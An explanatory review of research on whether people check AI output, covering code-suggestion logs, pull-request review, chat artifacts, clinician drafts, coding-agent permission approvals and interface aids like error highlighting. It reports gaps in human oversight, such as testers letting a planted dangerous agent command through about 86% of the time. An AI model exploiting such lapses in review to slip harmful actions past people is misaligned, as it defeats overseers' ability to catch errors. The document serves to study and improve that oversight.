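*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains that an assistant built into a code editor can record which suggestions developers accept, reject or later change. Outsiders seldom see these logs. Some research on whether developers trust the tools has co-authors from companies that want people to adopt them, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

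*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses six months of logs from a large technology company, covering about 66,000 inline completions shown to 113 developers on 12 projects. Each entry includes the code before the cursor, the suggested code, how long it took to appear, whether the developer accepted it, and any changes the developer made to it before the next suggestion. The entries don't show whether the suggested code was correct or whether the developer read it.

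The developers rejected most suggestions. Jiang and colleagues don't state an acceptance rate, but their prediction model's results imply a rate of about 10% in the most recent fifth of the data. They cite an older study in which developers rejected about 70% of suggestions from GitHub's Copilot. GitHub claimed that in February 2023 Copilot generated an average of 46% of its users' code. Those figures describe models that companies have long since replaced, and acceptance could have changed since then because of what tools suggest and how often, even if people check just as carefully.

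A low acceptance rate limits the miss rate only if many suggestions are wrong. The miss rate can't be higher than the acceptance rate divided by the share of suggestions that are wrong. If 40% of the suggestions in these logs were wrong, developers who accepted 10% of all suggestions accepted at most a quarter of the wrong ones. If only 5% were wrong, they could have accepted every wrong one.

Developers can also reject a suggestion without having caught an error. They may ignore correct code because it isn't what they had in mind. At this company, one developer told the tool's makers about rejecting suggestions that arrived too slowly, and several rejected them when frequent suggestions broke their concentration.

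### Who accepts suggestions

Jiang and colleagues compared accepted and rejected suggestions on dozens of features. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted a larger share of earlier ones, or if other suggestions on the same project had often been accepted. They also accepted more when suggestions were less frequent and when the project's files had less code before the cursor, perhaps because people starting something new are more open to help.

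Surprisingly, accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions of the editor. The company attributes this to programming libraries changing while the model was still trained on old data, so its code fitted less well over time. If that is right, developers noticed that the suggestions had got worse, which is some evidence that they looked at them.

The length of the suggestion, its similarity to the surrounding code and the time of day made no clear difference. The two most useful predictors were the developer's own record and the editor version. The developer's record could matter because some people accept code out of habit, or equally because some people do routine work in which the model is usually right. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how often each developer accepted wrong code and how often they accepted right code. The experiment with first-year programming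 students also lacked this comparison.

The researchers suggest using their model as a filter that hides suggestions a developer would probably reject. This would spare developers interruptions, but it would also raise the acceptance rate. In the recent data, developers accepted about 100 of every 1,000 suggestions. The filter would have shown only about 100 of those 1,000, including 86 that developers accepted. The acceptance rate would have risen from 10% to 86% without any change in how developers treated the suggestions. A difference in acceptance rates between two tools may therefore reflect a difference in their filters.

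A company could estimate the real miss rate in ordinary use by having experts judge a random sample of accepted and rejected suggestions. Suppose developers accepted 10% of suggestions, and the experts found that 10% of the accepted suggestions and 30% of the rejected ones were wrong. For every 1,000 suggestions, developers would have accepted 10 wrong ones and rejected 270 wrong ones, for a miss rate of about 4%. The rejected sample matters most here, but a company interested only in the quality of its code has little reason to collect it.

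### What stays in the file

Some researchers measure how much of the model's code people keep, which accounts for corrections made after they press Tab to accept it. For *Trust dynamics in AI-assisted development*, Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 developers and watched 10 at work. The developers often changed their minds about whether to trust a suggestion, and kept 52% of the original suggestions.

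This figure is good evidence that developers often accept code provisionally. It doesn't show what share of wrong suggestions they missed, because the suggestions they kept could include all of the wrong ones or none. It also comes from close observation of a few people, so it describes how developers behave with a researcher present better than how they behave in everyday work.

Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking CodeWhisperer*, logged the keystrokes of 10 computer science students who used Amazon's coding assistant on three sets of Python tasks. In the first set, 39% of the lines of code the students inserted remained unchanged in the file they handed in. The share rose to 58% in the second set and about 65% in the third.

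The researchers think the students were growing more confident in the tool. But the later tasks were also harder and different in kind, so the students may have been less sure how to improve the tool's output, or the tool may have suited those tasks better.

The logs also show why deleted text is a poor measure of caught errors. One student accepted a suggested comment about a program that prints your favourite colour, then deleted all but the opening words, "Write a program tha", and typed the instruction they wanted to give the tool. Students also deleted many comments that had only told the assistant what to write next. Retention figures count these deletions the same way as the removal of a bug.

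A more direct approach is to log the checks. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which people with AI help ran their code fewer times per hour, and treats this as a possible sign of too much trust. The difference could also arise because someone who receives a working block of code needs fewer runs to check it than someone who writes in small steps and has to find their own mistakes along the way.

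### Twice as many changes, with no more undone

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest record of what happens to AI-written code after it leaves the editor. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review before it is added to the shared code. Most of the AI use was through Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

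| | Before the rise in AI use | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Yet reverts, the pull requests that undo an earlier change, did not grow as a share of the total. If developers had started letting much more faulty code through, one might expect that share to have risen.

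Reverts, however, reflect only some of the errors that people missed at first and caught later. To lead to a revert, a fault has to get past the author and any reviewer, and then cause a problem that someone notices. That person has to trace the problem to a particular change and decide to undo the whole change instead of patching it. The billing program that ignored refunds, from the experiment with silent errors, might run for months before a customer complained. A developer would probably then add the missing refund handling without reverting the change.

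A steady share of reverts can also hide a change in how well developers check. Suppose 10% of proposed changes contain a fault and developers miss 30% of the faults, so they accept faulty code in 3% of changes. If a better model halves the faults to 5% but developers now miss 60% of them, the figure is still 3%. The company's code is no worse, but its developers catch only 40% of faults instead of 70%, so many more would get through if the model began making more of them.

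He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, each developer produced 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Reverts therefore rose in number but fell as a share of pull requests. Bug fixes grew even more, to 2.6 times the earlier number, but the researchers couldn't tell whether those fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

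The researchers tested whether developers were fixing the model's mistakes by looking at what they did in the week after an AI-authored change went in. The same developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. The developers therefore seem more likely to have been busy than to have been fixing the model's mistakes. The test is coarse, since the researchers couldn't see whether the later fix touched the same files.

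AI-authored pull requests were about 7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, meaning pull requests that undo earlier changes. The study didn't directly measure how often developers later undid the AI-written changes themselves.

### Colleagues who approve without comment

The review figures are better evidence of scrutiny than the reverts are. Multiplying the rows of the table gives rough counts. Changes that got a written comment went from about 8 per developer per month before the rise in AI use to about 9 in April 2026, while changes that got none went from about 13 to about 35. Reviewers seem to have commented about as much as before, even though there were twice as many changes and the typical change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

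He and colleagues found the same pattern among individual reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may approve a change without comment because they read it carefully and found no problems, so the count doesn't prove neglect. But they seem unlikely to have read twice as much code with the same care unless they spent much more time reviewing.

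Reviewers scrutinized AI-written code no less than other code. Among changes by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to final approval. The decline in checking seems to come from the volume of code, which AI increased. A separate chat that produced code just as quickly might have increased it too.

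*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing of the rest. When people took part, they were often steering the agent that wrote the code, and the researchers doubt that this should count as human oversight. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most GitHub pull requests written by a person and an AI together closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little stake in the project got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work.

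*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. A few prolific contributors whose changes get little review could produce such a gap, even if reviewers treat AI code no differently.

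When people do review AI-generated code, they may put more work into it than into reviewing human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds at their company.

All of these records cover review by a second person after the author has finished the code. An in-place interface might weaken the author's own checking, which happens before the pull request exists and leaves almost no trace in these records.

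### Conversations that produce a document or an app

Chat logs show something of that earlier stage, because some people check the model's output in their messages to it. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) used a model to mark whether each of 9,830 conversations from its Claude chat service contained any of 11 behaviours that the company regards as good practice. The conversations came from one week in January 2026. Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool, in 12.3% of them.

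People in those conversations gave more direction. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they questioned the result less:

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Pointing out missing context | 5.2 points lower |
| Checking facts | 3.7 points lower |
| Questioning the model's reasoning | 3.1 points lower |

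The smaller group had 1,209 conversations, so gaps of this size are unlikely to be chance. They are also a little more striking than they look, because one would expect more questioning in artifact conversations. Those conversations contained more refining than others, and people who kept refining an answer were 5.6 times as likely to question the model's reasoning as people who didn't.

Anthropic suggests that when work looks finished, it seems to need no further questions. Fluent prose in an editor raises the same worry. But the company also gives two other explanations, either of which could account for the whole difference.

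The first is that people ask for artifacts when facts matter less. As an invented example, suppose people point out missing context in 25% of conversations about factual matters and 10% of conversations about design, whatever form the output takes. If 70% of ordinary conversations are factual but only 35% of artifact conversations are, the overall rates are 20.5% and 15.25%. This 5.25-point gap would appear even if artifacts didn't make anyone check less carefully.

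The second is that people check artifacts outside the conversation. Someone who asks for a small program will probably run it, and someone who asks for a letter may show it to a colleague. A person who gets a plain answer has fewer ways to test it and may be more inclined to ask the model to justify it. Anthropic could only observe what people typed, so its record may miss most of the checking people do on artifacts.

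All the conversations took place in the chat service, so the index also doesn't compare a separate chat with in-place editing. A finished app or document that appears in the chat may still need to be copied into the user's own file, which gives the user another chance to read it. At most, the index supports the idea that people question finished-looking work less than they question conversation. That would apply equally to a ready-made draft in an editor and a complete email in a chat window.

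### Draft replies that clinicians leave unused

Hospitals provide a contrast. The model's draft appears in the clinician's own message window, but the scoping review and the guardrails study found that few clinicians in real-world pilots used the drafts, and that the drafts they used contained fewer errors than those they discarded. These findings count against a general tendency to accept whatever is already on the page, which would have led clinicians to send most of the drafts.

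This selection can keep errors away from patients even if clinicians are poor at correcting the drafts they choose. Suppose 10 out of 100 drafts are faulty and clinicians use 20 of the 100. If they choose without regard to quality, they will use about two faulty drafts. If they miss the fault two-thirds of the time, as physicians did in the simulated inbox, they will send one or two faulty replies. Clinicians who used all 100 drafts and missed faults at the same rate would send six or seven. Clinicians who use only some of the drafts will send even fewer faulty replies if they tend to avoid the faulty drafts.

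But low use of drafts is weaker evidence of careful checking than it seems. A clinician may skip a draft because it is long-winded or because typing "Yes, that's fine" is quicker, or may discard it without reading it. The drafts that clinicians use may be better simply because they answer easier messages, such as repeat prescription requests, which a model is less likely to get wrong. As models improve and clinicians use more of the drafts, catching the remaining errors will depend more on how carefully they read what they send.

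### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents ask for permission, so their makers can count how often users say yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes Claude Code's original settings, which required the agent to ask before every file change and every command it ran. A request to change a file works like a suggested edit, since the file stays the same until the user agrees.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the tool to stop asking about commands.

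Most requests are probably harmless, so even a user who checked each one would approve nearly all of them. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show whether users look at requests before approving them.

Anthropic therefore ran a test to measure the miss rate. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, so about 86% let it through. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

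The result fits both complacency and the low-prevalence effect. Having one dangerous request among dozens of routine ones is much closer to everyday conditions than having half the suggestions be false, as in some of the experiments. The miss rate is the highest among the studies that planted errors in a model's output.

There are good reasons not to apply the 86% figure to documents, or even to programmers at work. The testers used an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command couldn't harm their own work, so they had little to lose by approving one. A command may also be a line of cryptic symbols that people have to decode, which makes it harder to check than an edit to an email, which they can simply read. Finally, Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check, which caught 89% of the same commands.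 It therefore had no reason to choose conditions that favoured the testers.

The same users were far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of them when Claude Code set out what it intended to do and asked for approval. A plan comes once, before the work starts, when the user has stopped to read it and a mistake could waste an hour, whereas file changes and commands come by the dozen while the user is busy with other work. Some of the difference must also come from the fact that rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for a different one. Even so, the same people using the same tool can appear careful or careless depending on what they are asked to approve and how often.

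### Letting it run and stepping in

People who stop approving each step can still watch and interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretch of work the agent does after each message), compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions.

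Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same figures less favorably, stressing that experienced users give the agent far more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

The rise in interruptions may not mean that users are supervising more. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but once they switch off the requests, they can stop it only by interrupting. Suppose a turn brings three requests and the user refuses 3% of them, so that about 9% of turns include a refusal. If those refusals disappear and interruptions rise by four percentage points, the user is stepping in less often than before. The size of this effect depends on the true number of requests per turn, but counting only interruptions leaves it out.

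Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%. They stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%, and because they already had enough help to carry on alone in 7%. If the 32% holds for experienced users, they inform or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns. The logs don't record how often the agent goes wrong, so they can't be used to judge whether that is too few.

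Dropout also weakens the comparison by experience. People who found the agent unreliable probably gave up long before their 750th session, so those who remain may have had easier tasks or better results from the start. Their greater trust could be justified for their own work.

Reading everything the model writes is hardly practical. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each user message led to around 10 actions and 2,400 words of output on average. A typical session had about four such turns, or nearly 10,000 words, which would take about 40 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change and what code to write.

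The users who knew most about their task delegated the most work to the agent. Each message from an expert produced about 3,200 words of output, compared with 600 for a novice, and experts' sessions more often ended in success that the researchers could verify, such as passing tests. Leaving the details to the agent therefore needn't lead to bad results. But the comparison is partly circular, because Claude rated users' expertise from the same transcripts. One sign it used was whether the user corrected the agent or the reverse, so people who catch errors would count as experts for that reason.

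The code with silent errors in the programming experiment also passed its tests. Anthropic couldn't see whether people later used the code or threw it away, so an error that remained after a successful session might have reached customers or might have been discarded with the code.

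## What users say about their own checking

Logs record what people accepted, but not why they accepted it or whether they read it first. Users can supply some of this information by describing how they usually check, why they sometimes don't, and how much a text feels like their own. They can't report errors they never noticed, so surveys and interviews can't show how often users miss errors. In one small study, people who shared an editor with the AI tended to feel more involved than people who had only a chat, but the study didn't test whether they checked more.

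### A story written in a chat or an editor

In *Beyond chat* (Ocampo, Bown and Grace, 2025), 23 visitors to a museum event in Sydney in June 2023 each wrote a very short science fiction story with help from GPT-3.5. The researchers randomly gave 12 of them only a chat window and the other 11 a chat window beside an editor, where both the visitor and the model could change the story.

Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with 13 statements, and the groups gave similar answers on nine. On the rest, editor users agreed more that the story contained their own words and that they had felt immersed in the writing, while chat users agreed more that the AI did most of the work. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large.

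Participants' comments are consistent with this. One chat user compared the experience to giving someone a cake recipe and letting them bake it. Editor users more often wrote something themselves, then asked the model to improve or extend it.

But the chat group had no document to write in, and people who can only send messages will find few of their own words in the finished story. Office workers who use a separate chat usually have a document open as well, so the study is better evidence about the effect of having an editor at all than about where the model's output should appear.

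Ocampo and colleagues suggest that adding an editor could reduce overreliance, but they didn't measure whether it does. Their writing task, a story about life after 2050, also involved few facts to get wrong.

### Feeling involved

Involvement could help with checking, because someone who wrote the first draft knows what it is supposed to say and should be quicker to notice when the model changes its meaning.

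The second study by Ocampo and colleagues gives a reason for doubt. Twenty-five people used an improved editor running on GPT-4o, this time with no comparison group. One participant enjoyed the work but finished unsure which parts were theirs and which the AI had edited. Another had to read the text slowly to find the changes, and a third wanted a list of the grammar corrections to double-check them. All three said they had done most of the work themselves. They felt in charge of the text, as the writers with slanted autocomplete did, but had trouble noticing what had changed.

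Feeling like the author may even make people less critical of the AI's text. *PeerPen* (2026) describes a tool that helps people reply to others in online mental health support groups. One participant called the work a 50-50 effort and felt most ownership when they wrote a reply first and then used the tool to strengthen it. Two others felt that they were cleaning up the AI's text, which is a poor experience of authorship but quite close to checking.

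People can also feel invested in a text for reasons unrelated to how well they read it. Lou and colleagues cite Joshi and Vogel's finding that people who wrote longer prompts felt more personally invested in the result.

Some ways of restoring users' sense of ownership might make checking harder. In *Who Owns the Text?*, people felt less ownership of emails they wrote with AI suggestions than of emails they wrote alone, even though they had requested the suggestions. When the model imitated a sample of the person's writing, ownership ratings rose by about 0.43 points. But a suggestion in the user's own style is harder to recognise later as the model's.

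### Habits with a separate chat

Before testing InkSync, Laban and colleagues asked the 64 office workers in their study what they do when a chat returns a new version of a document. Most (86%) said they merge the changes by hand, 39% ask the chat for further revisions, and 17% copy the whole new version (people could give more than one answer). About a fifth of the 64 had never used a chat for writing, so the percentages probably cover only the 50 or so who had.

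Merging by hand requires people to choose what to take, which gives them a reason to read it.

About 60% of respondents said they check the model's information with an outside tool, such as a search engine. The researchers asked how they verify information, not how often, so someone who searches once a month could truthfully give the same answer as someone who always does. The researchers later invited the respondents to their experiments, in which participants without warnings accepted about three-quarters of the false suggestions. The customers in the experiments were imaginary, so participants may have checked less than they do at work, but they may also overestimate how much they check at work.

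Scientists who program describe similarly informal habits. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 written accounts, mostly from American universities. Each person described one recent task and how they had decided whether the AI's output was acceptable. They ran the code in 53% of the accounts, read it in 19%, used automated tests in 3% and asked someone else to review it in 2%.

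These figures are minimums because the researchers counted only the checks that people mentioned. Still, running the code was the only check reported in 31 of the 88 debugging accounts. Running the code can show that an error message has gone away, but it can miss errors that produce no message, as with the missing refunds.

Several people thought looking at a chart was enough to check it, and one said they would probably accept a chart immediately. A chart can look right and still leave out half the data. People who used AI for charts were nevertheless more confident than others that they could judge its output (4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.1).

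People who reported more kinds of checks were no more confident in their evaluation than people who reported fewer (correlation 0.05). People were more confident in their evaluation if they were also confident in the tool (0.33) or in their own ability to do the task without it (0.30). These results fit the experiment in which programmers who missed silent errors were about as confident as those who fixed them.

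Most of these scientists were describing a separate chat tool. In the larger survey that produced the accounts, *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025), 77.5% of AI users mainly used a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT, and 14.4% mainly used one made for programmers. Those who used the programming tools also had more experience, with a median of nine years of programming compared with six, so a simple comparison of the two groups' habits wouldn't isolate the effect of the interface.

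In the same survey, people who accepted more lines of code at once felt more productive. This was the strongest predictor of perceived productivity, but it explained only about 10% of the variation. If users judge a tool by how much usable-looking code it gives them, they will tend to prefer tools that insert a lot of it, whether or not they have time to read it.

To slow themselves down, several scientists who used AI for debugging had a rule against pasting in its code, and retyped or adapted it instead. That is easy to do with a chat, but a tool that writes directly to the file removes the step where they would do this.

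### Confidence and reasons for not checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with it and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. Critical thinking included setting goals and improving prompts as well as checking facts and judging quality, so the 59% doesn't measure how often people checked the output.

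People were less likely to report critical thinking when they were confident that the AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with half the odds, equivalent to going from a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking to about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with about 30% higher odds. General trust in AI made no clear difference once the researchers had accounted for confidence in the particular task.

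Lee and colleagues stress that these are correlations. People may be confident because the AI is good at a task. Checking less could also make people more confident. Suppose two clerks each receive ten false suggestions in a month. One catches eight, and the other, who checks less, catches two. The second clerk has seen a quarter as many mistakes and will probably think the tool is more reliable.

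Participants also explained what kept them from thinking critically. Their reasons match the terms of the cost-benefit rule quite well:

| Reason | People who gave it | Effect in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| They trusted or relied on the AI | 83 | Lower perceived chance of an error (*p*) |
| They didn't know how to improve the output | 72 | More effort to repair it (*r*) |
| They couldn't judge the output, for example because they didn't know the subject | 58 | Lower chance of finding an error (*d*) |
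| The task seemed trivial | 55 | Smaller loss (*L*) |
| They had no time | 44 | Higher cost of checking (*c*) |
| It wasn't part of their job | 11 | Smaller loss to them personally (*L*) |

In-place editing could help most with the second and fifth reasons because it makes changes easier to find and correct, but it does little to help someone who doesn't know the subject.

The table supports the idea that people often choose not to check, but the evidence is one-sided. People can report skipping a check because of a deadline, but someone whose mind wandered halfway through a paragraph may not know it and will probably remember reading the whole thing. Surveys will therefore tend to make checking look more deliberate than it is.

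People also said that evaluating output took less effort with AI in 55% of the examples where they rated it, and more effort in 16%. Some of this may reflect real help, such as feedback they would otherwise have had to ask a colleague for. But Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused putting less effort into the task with putting less effort into thinking critically, especially when they liked the result.

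The survey doesn't compare interfaces. Nearly all participants (97%) used ChatGPT at work, and 19% used Copilot inside Microsoft products such as Word. Participants named the tool in each example, so researchers could still compare the two kinds of use, although people probably choose different tools for different tasks.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

Checking often happens later, when the author rereads a document or a colleague questions something in it. At that point, it helps to know which parts came from the model. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people remember this.

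The researchers asked 184 people to think of 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then to write a sentence about each. Participants used a chatbot in a sidebar for half the ideas and half the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether they had come up with the idea and the wording alone or with the AI's help. Guessing would be right half the time.

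| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |

The last row is the most worrying. When people had put the AI's idea into their own words, they usually remembered the idea as their own. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and was, if anything, slightly higher when they were wrong.

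The writers interviewed for *Reactive Writers* often did much the same with inline completions. If the travel clerk rewrites the sentence about the museum, they may later remember the museum as their own recommendation and see no need to look it up. The programmers in Tang and colleagues' study tended to fix more bugs when they knew a model had written the code, so forgetting the source could well reduce checking.

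Zindulka and colleagues didn't test that last step, or completions at the cursor. When participants couldn't remember who had written a sentence, they guessed the AI about 60% of the time. Mistaking their own sentence for the AI's is the safer error, since it might lead them to check their own work unnecessarily. Participants also couldn't consult old chats or revision histories, which would help people trace a sentence's origin.

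Fifty-eight percent of participants said they had used writing style as a clue. A model that imitates its user would weaken that clue. An editor can compensate by keeping a record of the text it inserted, as InkSync's audit view does. But that record would miss a suggestion that the user dismissed and then typed in different words.

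## Experiments with warnings, highlights and extra steps

People catch more errors when a tool highlights passages that may be wrong, and questions that make them examine a model's plan can also help. Telling people only that a model wrote something seems to help less. In most of these experiments, everyone saw the same output and one feature of the interface varied, so they isolate that feature's effect better than the comparisons between chats and editors do. But none of them tested whether people catch more errors in an editor than in a separate chat.

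### Highlighting likely errors

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment that researchers at MIT and the consulting firm Accenture reported in 2024. Accenture employees who work in business research wrote summaries of two company profiles. They received text from ChatGPT and the prompts used to generate it, and could use as much of the text as they liked. They had 70 hours and could consult any source. Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, reports 140 participants.

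One group saw plain text. A second saw possible errors in orange and, below the text, a blue list of things from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. The third saw all of this plus purple highlights on phrases that were probably right because they matched the prompt and reference sources.

| | No highlights | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and likely correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions caught | 17% | 54% | 48% |
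| Extra time, first summary | – | No clear difference | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | No clear difference | 61% |

People without highlights also missed 31% more errors in the first summary and 10% more in the second. These are relative differences, and the article doesn't give the miss rates themselves.

The gain was largest for omissions, which are hard to notice because there is no text to read. The physicians who sent replies without urgent safety advice missed this kind of error, and a list of what is missing gives people something to check. Even with the list, participants missed about half the omissions, though they may have thought some weren't worth adding.

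People took longer when text that was probably right was marked, and they didn't catch more omissions. Highlighting only what needs attention seems better, but it may still take extra time. With about 47 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an increase in time of 10% or so.

A real tool would probably do worse than Accenture's hypothetical one, whose highlights the researchers produced partly by hand. Software working alone would leave more errors unmarked, and users might take unmarked text as safe. Suppose people catch 40% of errors without highlights, but with them catch 70% of marked errors and only 20% of unmarked ones. A tool that marks 80% of errors would then raise the overall catch rate to 60%, but one that marks fewer than 40% would lower it. The researchers planted some unmarked errors, but MIT Sloan Management Review doesn't separately report how many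 of these errors people caught.

When the researchers asked participants whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for, all three groups gave nearly the same answer. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Gosline, an MIT researcher on the project, told Stackpole that this suggests people overestimate their ability to spot errors. The result may also mean that highlights show people errors without teaching them where to look, in which case the benefit would end once the highlights were removed.

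Like InkSync's warnings about new facts, these highlights pointed to particular passages. The general warnings about slanted autocomplete didn't, and they failed.

### Marking uncertain code

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared two ways of choosing which code to highlight. Thirty programmers did three Python tasks, with 10 minutes for each, starting from faulty completions by Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. In one task they saw no highlights. In another, the tool highlighted pieces of code to which Codex had assigned a relatively low probability. In the third, it highlighted pieces that at least four of six other programmers had changed when repairing the same code.

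| | No highlights | Improbable code | Code that others had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Highlighting improbable code didn't help. The highlights often fell on correct code, and one participant saw so many that they ignored them all. Highlights based on other people's repairs worked better. Programmers changed or removed about 65% of the pieces marked this way, compared with 47% of the same pieces when nothing was marked. They also finished about a minute sooner than with highlights on improbable code. The difference in tests passed could be due to chance, and many people ran out of time.

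Even accurate highlights may distract people from other faults. In one task, deleting a highlighted zero was enough to pass the supplied tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine people with that highlight handed in the program with this fault, as did five of the 21 without it. The three with the highlight handed in their work sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, possibly because they trusted it to show every fault. There are too few cases to be sure.

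A real tool can't ask six programmers to repair the code first, so newer work tries to predict their repairs. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, had models write programs and ran hidden tests on them. When a program failed, stronger models looked for the smallest change that would fix it. The researchers then trained a small model to estimate the chance that each line would need changing. They wanted calibrated estimates, meaning that about 30% of the lines given a 30% chance should need changing.

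They scored the estimates by comparing them with a lazy forecast that gives every line the same chance. If *B* is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, the score is

(*B* for the lazy forecast − *B* for the tool) ÷ *B* for the lazy forecast.

A perfect tool scores 1, and one no better than the lazy forecast scores 0. The best method scored about 0.2. Suppose 10 lines in every 100 are faulty. The lazy forecast of 10% then has a *B* of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A tool would score about 0.2 if it marked 10 lines, five of them faulty, and gave sensible odds for the rest, which would include the other five faulty lines.

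In the earlier invented example, a tool that marked half the errors would raise the catch rate only from 40% to 45%. These estimates are useful, but probably not yet good enough for people to skip the unmarked lines. Gros and Devanbu tested the estimates against known repairs, not with programmers.

Better predictions may not be enough, either. *QE4PE* (2025) tested highlights with professional translators who were correcting machine-translated drafts. The effect on speed and quality depended on the language, the subject and how fast the translator worked. Highlights made by people helped little more than automatic ones, and the translators rated the two similarly. Translators have to read every sentence anyway, so they may gain less than programmers from being told where to look.

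### Telling people that a model wrote it

Labelling code as AI-written is much easier than listing its likely errors. In the study by Tang and colleagues, programmers who knew that Copilot had written the code fixed somewhat more bugs. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), which tracked programmers' eyes as they reviewed code, is less encouraging. People had written all the code, but the researchers presented some of it as a model's work, so any difference in behaviour came from what reviewers believed about the code.

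Reviewers looked longer at the supposed AI code, but they didn't seem to review it more thoroughly. The researchers measured thoroughness indirectly, by the length of the eyes' jumps between points. They concluded that reviewers need instructions on how to check AI code, since advice to be extra careful isn't enough.

The two studies' results may differ because Tang and colleagues asked people to find and repair bugs, which gave them a use for the extra time. Reviewers in the newer study did find it helpful to see the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, because they could compare the code with what someone had asked for. An in-place tool could easily keep the prompt beside each change, but many leave it in a chat panel or discard it.

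### The effort of correcting an error

The cost-benefit account predicts that people will let more errors through when fixing them takes work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 people in *Bias in the Loop*, the experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite. Participants looked at tables from company reports and judged whether an AI had extracted the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions, though the researchers had actually chosen the figures. Half of the participants also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one.

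Each person saw 10 tables. The first three belonged to another part of the experiment, so the results cover only the other seven. In those seven, four of the AI's figures were wrong and three were right.

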